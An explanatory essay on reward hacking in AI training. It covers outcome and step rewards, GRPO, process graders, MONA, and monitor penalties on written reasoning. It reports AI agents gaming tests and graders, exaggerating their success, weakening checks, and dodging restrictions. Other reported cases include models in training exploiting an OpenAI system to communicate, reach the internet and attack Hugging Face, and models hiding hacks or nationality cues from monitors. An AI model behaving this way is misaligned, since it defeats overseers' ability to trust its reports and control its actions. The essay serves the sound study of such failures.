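Defenders of outcome rewards argue that most reward hacking comes from bad tests, which developers can fix. They can hide the tests from the agent, stop it from changing the scoring software, and repair a task whenever someone finds a new trick. METR considers repairing the scoring more robust than punishing the model when a monitor catches it cheating, since punishment may teach the model to cheat less visibly. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making tasks harder to exploit reduces hacking.

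The earlier example indicates how good the repairs have to be. Let h be the success rate of honest work, c the success rate of the trick before the repair, and d the share of successful tricks that the repaired tests catch. Training stops favouring the trick when c(1 − d) falls below h, or

d > 1 − h / c.

If honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time and the trick 90 percent, the tests have to catch more than two-thirds of the tricks. But if the task is so hard that honest work succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the tests have to catch more than 94 percent.

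This may be one reason researchers disagree about whether newer models cheat less. A more capable model succeeds honestly more often, so on the same tasks it has less to gain from cheating. But it can also find more tricks, and developers give it harder tasks. *SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, found less hacking by more capable models. The software company Cursor found the opposite, except among OpenAI's GPT models. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

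Rogero collected other high figures from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems, and the reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. If Opus 4.8 had passed 80 percent of the problems, it would have worked out only about 30 percent by itself. It might have solved some of the others honestly if it had been unable to look them up, so its score could be inflated by less than this difference.

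These studies used different tasks and definitions, and some chose tasks that were easy to exploit, so nobody can combine their results into a single trend. Hacking also occurs outside tests. In August 2026 the research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work and found many cases in which an agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. It rated nearly 2 percent of the records as severe.

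Blocking one trick can also lead an agent to look for another. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked some ways for agents to look up answers online, the agents tried other commands to get around the restrictions. In a more serious case at OpenAI in 2026, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain control of it. OpenAI discovered this in early July, after the system crashed. It removed the models' access, repaired the faults they had used and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

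## Easy and hard problems in outcome-rewarded training

Besides managing their numbers, many contractors gave little help to clients who were unlikely to earn them a fee. Training on outcomes can also neglect hard problems, but for a different reason. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same score, so training cannot favor the ones that came closest.

Much of the research on this concerns *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means that software can check each result. The model attempts a problem several times, and the training program gives each attempt a weight:

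weight = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores in the group. Training uses this weight in the same way as the adjustment described earlier for coding agents, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### What a model can learn from eight attempts

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If four succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the weights are +1 and −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group.

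The table shows how often each kind of group occurs.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | All eight fail | Some succeed, some fail | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

Learning nothing from a problem does little harm if the model already solves it 99 percent of the time. If the model solves a problem only 1 percent of the time, it has a lot left to learn, but it learns nothing from more than nine in ten groups of attempts.

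Such groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 percent of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model failed every attempt on 82.9 percent of a hard set of problems before training, and still did so on 78.2 percent after one pass through the training data.

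### Extra weight for rare successes

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias, giving very easy and very hard problems more weight than they would have if the aim were simply to raise the average success rate. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both the division and an adjustment for the length of each answer. In the paper's experiments, Dr. GRPO produced shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy, but the results do not isolate the effect of difficulty weighting because both changes were made together.

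A contract designer would see this bias as differential payment. If a share s of the attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of √((1 − s) / s), which is 2.6 times as high at one success in eight as at four in eight. Carter and Whitworth's proposed fee for employment contractors, which rises as a client's predicted chance of work falls, would be four times as high in the same comparison. Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of training's influence that goes to the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved results on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled.

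Even with the division, hard problems have little influence on training. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, a problem with a 50 percent success rate affects training about 18 times as much as one with a 1 percent rate. Without the division, the ratio would be about 25. A contractor that hears of a higher fee can start helping hard clients to earn it, but training can respond only to successes the model has already had. A higher weight on success therefore has no effect on a group that contains none.

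Some developers discard problems on which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, since these have no effect on training. The system in *DAPO* (2025) draws new problems to replace them until the batch is full, and it reached the same performance faster. But the replacements are mostly problems of middling difficulty, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) warns that this may limit improvement at the edge of a model's ability.

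Concentrating on the middle can still be a sensible use of computing power. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure, for a success rate of p:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1.

That is three attempts at a 50 percent success rate and 100 at 1 percent. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training on problems of different difficulty, keeping the total number of attempts the same. Medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in all three model settings.

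Discarding groups may also change what a model learns from the hard problems that remain. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), discarding mostly increases the penalty on wrong answers. With a 1 percent success rate, only about 7 percent of wrong answers are in a group of eight that also contains a right one. Discarding the other groups therefore makes the average penalty on a wrong answer about 15 times larger, while the average credit for a right answer hardly changes. But right answers are much more common in the groups that remain, and the weights within each group still add up to zero, so this imbalance may matter less than it seems.

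### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

If hard problems have so little influence, training might make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve without helping it solve new ones. The model might even lose the ability to solve some problems. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem is p, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

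Suppose a model solves problem A in 50 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 95 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate has risen from 26 to 47.5 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only A.

*DeepSeekMath* had reported that GRPO made right answers more consistent without raising pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a wider dispute over this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a large starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems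 than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions the models solved on an easy mathematics test. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model to 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because each program had to pass every test.

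Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured the effect again but disagree about what it means. The table shows their results for ordinary GRPO on mathematics tests.

| Study and test | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within 256 attempts, before → after |
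|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| Zhou, MATH500 | 34.5% → 74.1% | 96.2% → 97.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |

Most gains with one attempt are large, while the changes with 256 attempts are small and go in both directions. The fall on AIME 2025 amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

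Zhou argues that the losses are concentrated among problems the starting model solved in roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of attempts. The model seldom gets a success to learn from on these problems, while training on other problems keeps changing its general behaviour and can make it lose the rare solutions it had. Zhou reports that pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points. The size of this drop is uncertain, because the paper counts 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems.

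Yuan and colleagues think that training does extend a model's range, but that developers then train for too long on problems it can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average success in one attempt on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model later lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. A model would learn nothing from those failed attempts under standard GRPO, so the researchers gave every wrong answer a score of −1 without subtracting the average, which pushed the model away from those answers.

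Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, is less optimistic about new abilities. Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models and divided the gains into three parts. On physics problems, the models gained an average of 1.7 percentage points from finishing within the length limit, 2.6 from being right more often after finishing, and 0.3 from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 percent of these apparent gains held up. With eight attempts per problem, the study could not detect the loss of solutions that appear once in a hundred tries.

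The clearest recent evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing as the number of attempts grew, so the starting model might eventually have solved some of the 33.

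Studies of what happens inside models also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that are linked to reasoning and emerged only during training. Both findings can be true, since a new feature might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

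Greater reliability is the best-supported effect of outcome training. The evidence for narrowing is weaker, and *AuXSpec* shows that it does not always occur. Most of these experiments used fairly small models and mathematics problems, so they are a limited guide to training the most capable agents on long tasks.

### Ways to learn from hard problems

A developer can have the model make more attempts at hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of 11 attempts is enough to get 95 percent of the possible training signal from a problem the model solves half the time, but that a problem it solves 5 percent of the time needs 69. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more attempts for this reason. Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from eight to 32 for every problem. Pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

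Difficulty weighting puts more of the training on problems the model rarely solves. Yuan and colleagues weighted each problem by how much they estimated training on it could still raise pass@k, and dropped problems the model already solved fairly often. On AIME 2025, this raised pass@256 from the starting model's 53.3 percent to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems. The trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 9.9 percent, slightly below the 10.8 percent for ordinary GRPO.

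Zhou instead tried to protect rare abilities. If the starting model failed a problem eight times, training kept the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 was 73.0 percent with this protection and 68.3 percent without it. The single-attempt success rate was also higher with it.

Curricula match problems to the model's current ability, and some add hints or worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of curriculum training on five models. In each round they measured which problems the model could solve, gave it worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, and then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions came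 from a teacher model, so this does not show that outcome rewards alone would have had the same effect. Yang, however, found that hints giving the physical set-up of hard problems, supplied in five different ways, did not clearly improve a model's results on new problems.

Only difficulty weighting works much like differential payment. Extra attempts are closer to a minimum service guarantee, because the developer spends compute on a hard problem whether or not the model solves it. Worked solutions are like teaching a contractor how to help a kind of client it has never placed in a job. Developers can also measure difficulty more directly than Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which set fees by which benefit a client claimed. They can let the model try a problem hundreds of times. Eight attempts are often too few, because the model will usually fail all eight on a problem it solves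 1 percent of the time, just as it would on an impossible one.

The comparison with parking is limited because contractors and models neglect hard cases for different reasons. A contractor parks a client when it expects helping that person to cost more than it earns. In GRPO, the model makes all eight attempts at a hard problem rather than saving effort, but it gets no signal to learn from if they all fail. We therefore can't use evidence about how contractors respond to fees to predict how much a model will neglect hard problems.

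### Agents that could skip hard work

An agent in real use might also neglect hard problems in a way closer to parking. If a user asks it to repair ten faults, it could fix the seven easy ones and stop. Training could encourage this if the reward gave partial credit and penalised long answers. Suppose each repair adds 1 to the reward and further work on a fault reduces it by 0.1. If that work raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.2. If it raises the chance by only 5 points, the expected reward falls by 0.05, and training would favour giving up.

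Some developers do penalise length. One model in Yang's sample was trained with a penalty on answers above a certain length. But other features of training encourage longer answers. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its whole length, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. Yang found that training shortened answers under tight length limits and lengthened them under generous ones. In Yang's own training run, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, but accuracy did not change on problems the model finished both before and after training. The model therefore seems to have been hesitating less rather than giving up.

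None of these studies tested whether deployed agents choose easy subtasks or abandon hard ones early. Transluce's records of agents exaggerating their success are not direct evidence that they do, because an agent can exaggerate after working hard and failing. A better test would give agents equally valuable subtasks of different difficulty and measure how much work they do on each, with and without a length penalty.

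## Rewarding AI agents step by step

A process reward can distinguish a failed attempt that went wrong in its last line from one that went wrong in its first, but somebody has to judge the steps.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained one version of a large language model only on its own attempts that reached the right answer, and another on complete worked solutions. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected which to submit. The researchers counted wrong answers and had people check the reasoning behind right ones.

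| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| A reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on right answers produced almost as many correct results as training on worked solutions, and needed only a number for each problem. But the reasoning was often bad. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the right number of face masks. The error rates for reasoning are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure is the average of the 7.9 percent of solutions in which both checkers found a mistake and the 31.7 percent in which at least one did.

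Faulty reasoning became much rarer when the model trained on a reward model's scores. That reward model had learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores matched people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time and its own training labels 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that bad steps were easier for it to recognise than wrong answers. They warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

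In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 judgements of single steps, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. This time process supervision clearly led to better final answers too, and the process-supervised model solved 78 percent of a representative set of test problems. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

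### The safety argument

Some researchers wanted to supervise process for reasons other than accuracy. Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, pointed out in its essay *The spectrum* (2022) that engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by when they built the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way.

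It argued that some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years, don't produce results in time to train on. It also argued that as systems become more capable, they will eventually find it easier to corrupt an outcome measure than to do the work. If people instead approve each part of a system because they understand what it contributes, there is no outcome measure to corrupt.

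Uesato and colleagues describe a similar danger. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, an action does not score higher for changing their later preferences.

Ought accepted that developers could almost always improve a system's performance on any one measure by training the whole system on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way had already beaten more structured ones. The same has since happened in mathematical reasoning, where most developers reward only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using process reward models to train R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The first is that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. The second is that it is hard to tell whether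 a step is right, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. The third is that a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training.

### Training and fooling a step grader

A developer trains a process reward model on solutions with a label for each step. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct and the rest incorrect, and the model learned to predict these labels.

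Developers can avoid human labels by having a model finish each partial solution several times and scoring each step by the share of tries that reach the right answer, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. If six of eight tries succeed from the end of step 3 but only one of eight from the end of step 4, the steps score 0.75 and 0.125, and step 4 probably contains a mistake. However, the method can give a wrong step a high score if the model tends to recover from it. For proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes labels from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics, and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary language.

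A model can still game the grader, however good the labels are. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. One grader gave each solution the score of its weakest step. Within 100 rounds of training with it, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes and therefore no weak step to lower the score.

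With another grader, which estimated the chance of eventual success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. The model learned to write elaborate wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The model had scored 0.25 before training, so style accounted for 43 percent of its gain.

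This was a severe test, because the model had little chance of solving such hard problems honestly and no part of its reward depended on the answer. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports a model that learned to give empty or nonsensical answers because a grader scored them highly. A second grader can help expose the problem. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model using scores from one process reward model as the reward. That grader gave the trained model's work an average of 0.51, while another grader not used in the training gave it 0.03.

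Some step rewards do not need a learned grader. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, checked each step of a very small model's work against the calculations in a reference solution. The model answered 63.7 percent of school arithmetic problems correctly when only the steps were rewarded, compared with 53.8 percent when only the answer was. Yet in a sample of 45 problems, only 22 percent of the step-rewarded solutions were logically sound, compared with 40 percent of the answer-rewarded ones. The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight raised the share of sound solutions to 60 percent, with 61.1 percent of answers correct. The sample is small, but it suggests that a solution can contain correct calculations and still be poorly reasoned.

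### Keeping the best result best

A developer who adds step rewards wants the agent to learn faster without learning to prefer worse results. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the condition for this. An agent that maximises step rewards will also get the best final results if, and only if, at every point in the task,

best actions by total step reward ⊆ best actions by final result.

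The symbol means that everything in the first set must also be in the second. "Total" includes the rewards the agent can still earn later, assuming it acts as well as possible from then on.

Step rewards do not have to estimate the chance of success accurately, as long as they give the better action the higher reward. Suppose an agent can take one action before it submits a repair to a program. The repair works 90 percent of the time if the agent reads the error log, and 60 percent of the time if it runs the program again. A reward of 0.1 for reading the log and nothing for running the program would be enough to teach it to read the log. A reward of 0.5 for reading the log and 1 for running the program would teach it the worse choice, and a reward of 1 for either would give it no reason to prefer the log.

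The condition is hard to check in a real task, because a developer who knew the best action at every point would have little need to train an agent. It also concerns an agent that has fully learned to maximise its reward, and does not predict how quickly training will produce one. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the latest evidence can easily violate the condition, because earlier evidence may change what the agent should do next.

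*Potential-based shaping* meets the condition by design. The developer gives every situation a number, called its potential, which reflects how promising it looks. Each action then earns

step reward = potential after the action − potential before it,

in addition to the reward for the final result. When the task ends, the potential returns to zero. (If the training counts later rewards for less, the formula discounts the "after" term at the same rate.)

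Suppose a program passes two of its four tests, and each passing test adds 0.1 to the potential. An agent earns 0.1 by making a third test pass and loses 0.1 if it later breaks that test. It earns 1 at the end if all four tests pass.

| Attempt | Step rewards | Taken back at the end | Total from steps | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both failing tests pass | +0.1, +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1 |
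| Fixes one test, breaks it, fixes it again | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every attempt gets the same total reward for its steps, whatever route it takes, so only the final reward can make one attempt score higher than another. The boat in the racing game could not have gained by circling if it had lost points for going backwards. English councils, by contrast, could keep their payment for a family that improved and then relapsed.

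Shaping helps a learner that credits each action separately, because the reward comes right after the action that earned it. It doesn't help a method that gives the whole attempt one score and subtracts the group's average, because shaping changes every attempt's score by the same −0.2, which the subtraction removes. Shaping also keeps the faults of the final reward. If an agent can earn the 1 by tampering with the tests, tampering remains as attractive as before.

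### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method for cases where the final reward cannot be trusted. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a blog post on the idea that Ought had promoted, treats MONA as another name for it. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what counts towards the training of each action:

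ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer, a person or another AI model, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through actions whose value the overseer can foresee.

In the first experiment, a Gemini model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's score depended on passing those tests. For example, if the program should recognise prime numbers, tests that try only 2, 3 and 5 are correct, but a program that always answers "prime" will pass them.

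Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 1, and the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, which earn 2 in total against 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for the tests, so both kinds earn 1 and training does not push the model towards easy ones. With real models, ordinary training produced easy tests, high measured scores and programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The programs were better under MONA but the measured scores were lower, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the worse model.

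The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

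The monitor's penalty may not have caused this concealment. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left them out. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent was meant to push just one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent with ordinary training used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's judgement less accurate, the agent needed a longer planning horizon, meaning it had to take more of its later rewards into account, to do the task well. Even with a very inaccurate overseer, they could find a horizon that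 was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera and collect the double reward.

MONA depends on keeping results out of the overseer's judgement. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking how it turned out. The agent soon learned to sway the copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out process reward models trained by the common method of scoring steps by how often they lead to a right answer, because this method brings later results back into the reward.

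MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can reliably judge, though they are unsure how small that would be for a very capable agent.

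The main drawback is losing good ideas that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Paying doctors in Karnataka to follow guidelines could likewise have discouraged a skilled doctor from using a better treatment. Ordinary training was clearly the better choice for Go, where the rules define winning exactly. MONA makes more sense when nobody can tell whether a surprising success is a real discovery or a way of gaming the reward.

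Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and repair most reward hacking. That advice looks weaker now that OpenAI has taken more than two months to notice that models in training were exploiting one of its internal systems. MONA is designed to prevent exploits that take several steps to produce a reward, but nobody has shown that it would work in training at OpenAI's scale, or how much less capable it would make the models.

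### Combining steps and results

Several 2026 methods reward good steps only when the final answer is right. *H²R* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, uses the rule

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p / 4) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong,

where p is the score for the steps. A right answer with a p of 2 earns 0.8, while a wrong answer earns nothing even with a perfect p. In the experiments, this strict rule led to 45.7 percent accuracy. A looser version reached 41.3 percent, and rewarding steps regardless of the answer reached 39.1 percent.

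*H²R* also reports that the share of wrong answers with high step scores fell from 34.2 percent without the rule to zero with it. The zero may partly reflect how the rule treats wrong answers, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. *StructReward* (2026) applies the same principle to problems with images by multiplying the step score by the score for the answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an agent whose reward was the sum of a score for behaviour and a score for correct answers. The agent learned to collect points for behaviour without getting more answers right, and by step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. According to the guide, changing the weight given to each score would only shift the problem, because the agent could still earn behaviour points without a correct answer.

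Even under the strict rule, training can favour a less accurate method, which breaks Wu and colleagues' condition. With the *H²R* formula, a method that is right half the time and always earns full marks for its steps gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that is right 70 percent of the time but earns no marks for its steps averages only 0.42. The rule also does not help with problems where every attempt fails.

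Agrawal and colleagues took the opposite approach in *VeriGate*, using step scores only when every attempt had failed and otherwise training on the final answers. On one mathematics test, a small model scored 41.6 percent with this method, 39.8 percent with outcome rewards alone and 14.2 percent when step scores replaced outcome rewards. A larger model scored 62.3, 61.7 and 61.0 percent respectively. Limiting step scores to cases where every attempt had failed avoided the damage they could do to the small model, but on this test it improved only slightly on outcome rewards alone.

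For agents that operate phones or websites, a developer can reward *milestones*, such as opening the right app or finding the search button. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had an AI model extract milestones from successful attempts and update them when the agent found a better route. The agent had to reach them in order. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reached a milestone earned extra reward. A failed attempt earned partial credit for the share of milestones it reached.

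| Reward used in training | Android tasks | Simple web-style tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Final result | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Model-graded steps | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones and final result | 44.0% | 61.1% |

The combination worked best on both sets of tasks, and again when the researchers repeated the comparison with a smaller model. They also report that it doubled the success rate of outcome training on the hardest Android tasks, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent, but that means four tasks out of 21 instead of two. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method does not cancel the milestone reward when an attempt fails, so it could in principle favour an agent that reaches many milestones and never finishes. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by shrinking the milestone reward during training until the final result dominates.

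A developer may also be able to train a step grader without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked a model to think about each solution, label its steps and judge whether the whole solution was right. They rewarded the model only for judging the whole solution correctly. Checking the steps helped it make that judgement, so it became better at both. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, its score for finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

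The same approach helped much less with records of AI agents using tools and searching for information. On these, the model correctly identified the first error in 49.1 percent of cases, up from 43.7 percent. The two tests use different scoring, so the gains are not directly comparable, but Fan and colleagues' theory predicts a gap of this kind. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model must learn to spot wrong steps to predict which answers are right. An agent can make a useless search or click the wrong button and still finish its task, and it can act sensibly throughout and fail because a website is down. The result is then weak evidence about the steps, so training a grader on results does less to teach it to judge them.

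## Monitoring and penalising how an AI agent worked

A developer can also pay for the result and step in only when the agent has behaved unacceptably:

reward = score for the result − λ × the monitor's score for misconduct.

The *monitor* is a program or AI model that looks for misconduct, and λ sets how heavily its findings count. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly suggested that employers can forbid certain activities when they cannot measure good work. Penalising misconduct is easier for the overseer than giving a process reward, because someone who can't tell which of two repairs to a program is better can still see that deleting the failing tests is cheating.

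A monitor can check an agent's finished work, its actions, or the reasoning that many models write before they act. Suppose an agent has to repair a payroll program. The finished program may contain a list of expected answers where there should be a calculation. The log of the agent's actions may show that it opened a file holding those answers, and in its written reasoning the agent may have stated that it planned to copy them.

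The agent can alter its reasoning much more easily than the log or the product. It only has to leave out the sentence about copying the answers, and it can still copy them. The computer system keeps the log, so an agent that can't tamper with it has to act differently to produce a clean one. To produce a clean product, the agent has to write a different program that still passes the tests. Yet the reasoning is often the most informative of the three, because a log can show that the agent opened a file but not why.

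### Penalising written reasoning

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied penalising a model for reward hacking seen in its reasoning. They showed that the penalty can fail to stop the hacking and can lead to obfuscated reasoning, which no longer shows what the model is doing, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026).

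*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026), in a series of forum posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

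If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10 percent, and one who counted hacking-related words would have seen a much larger fall.

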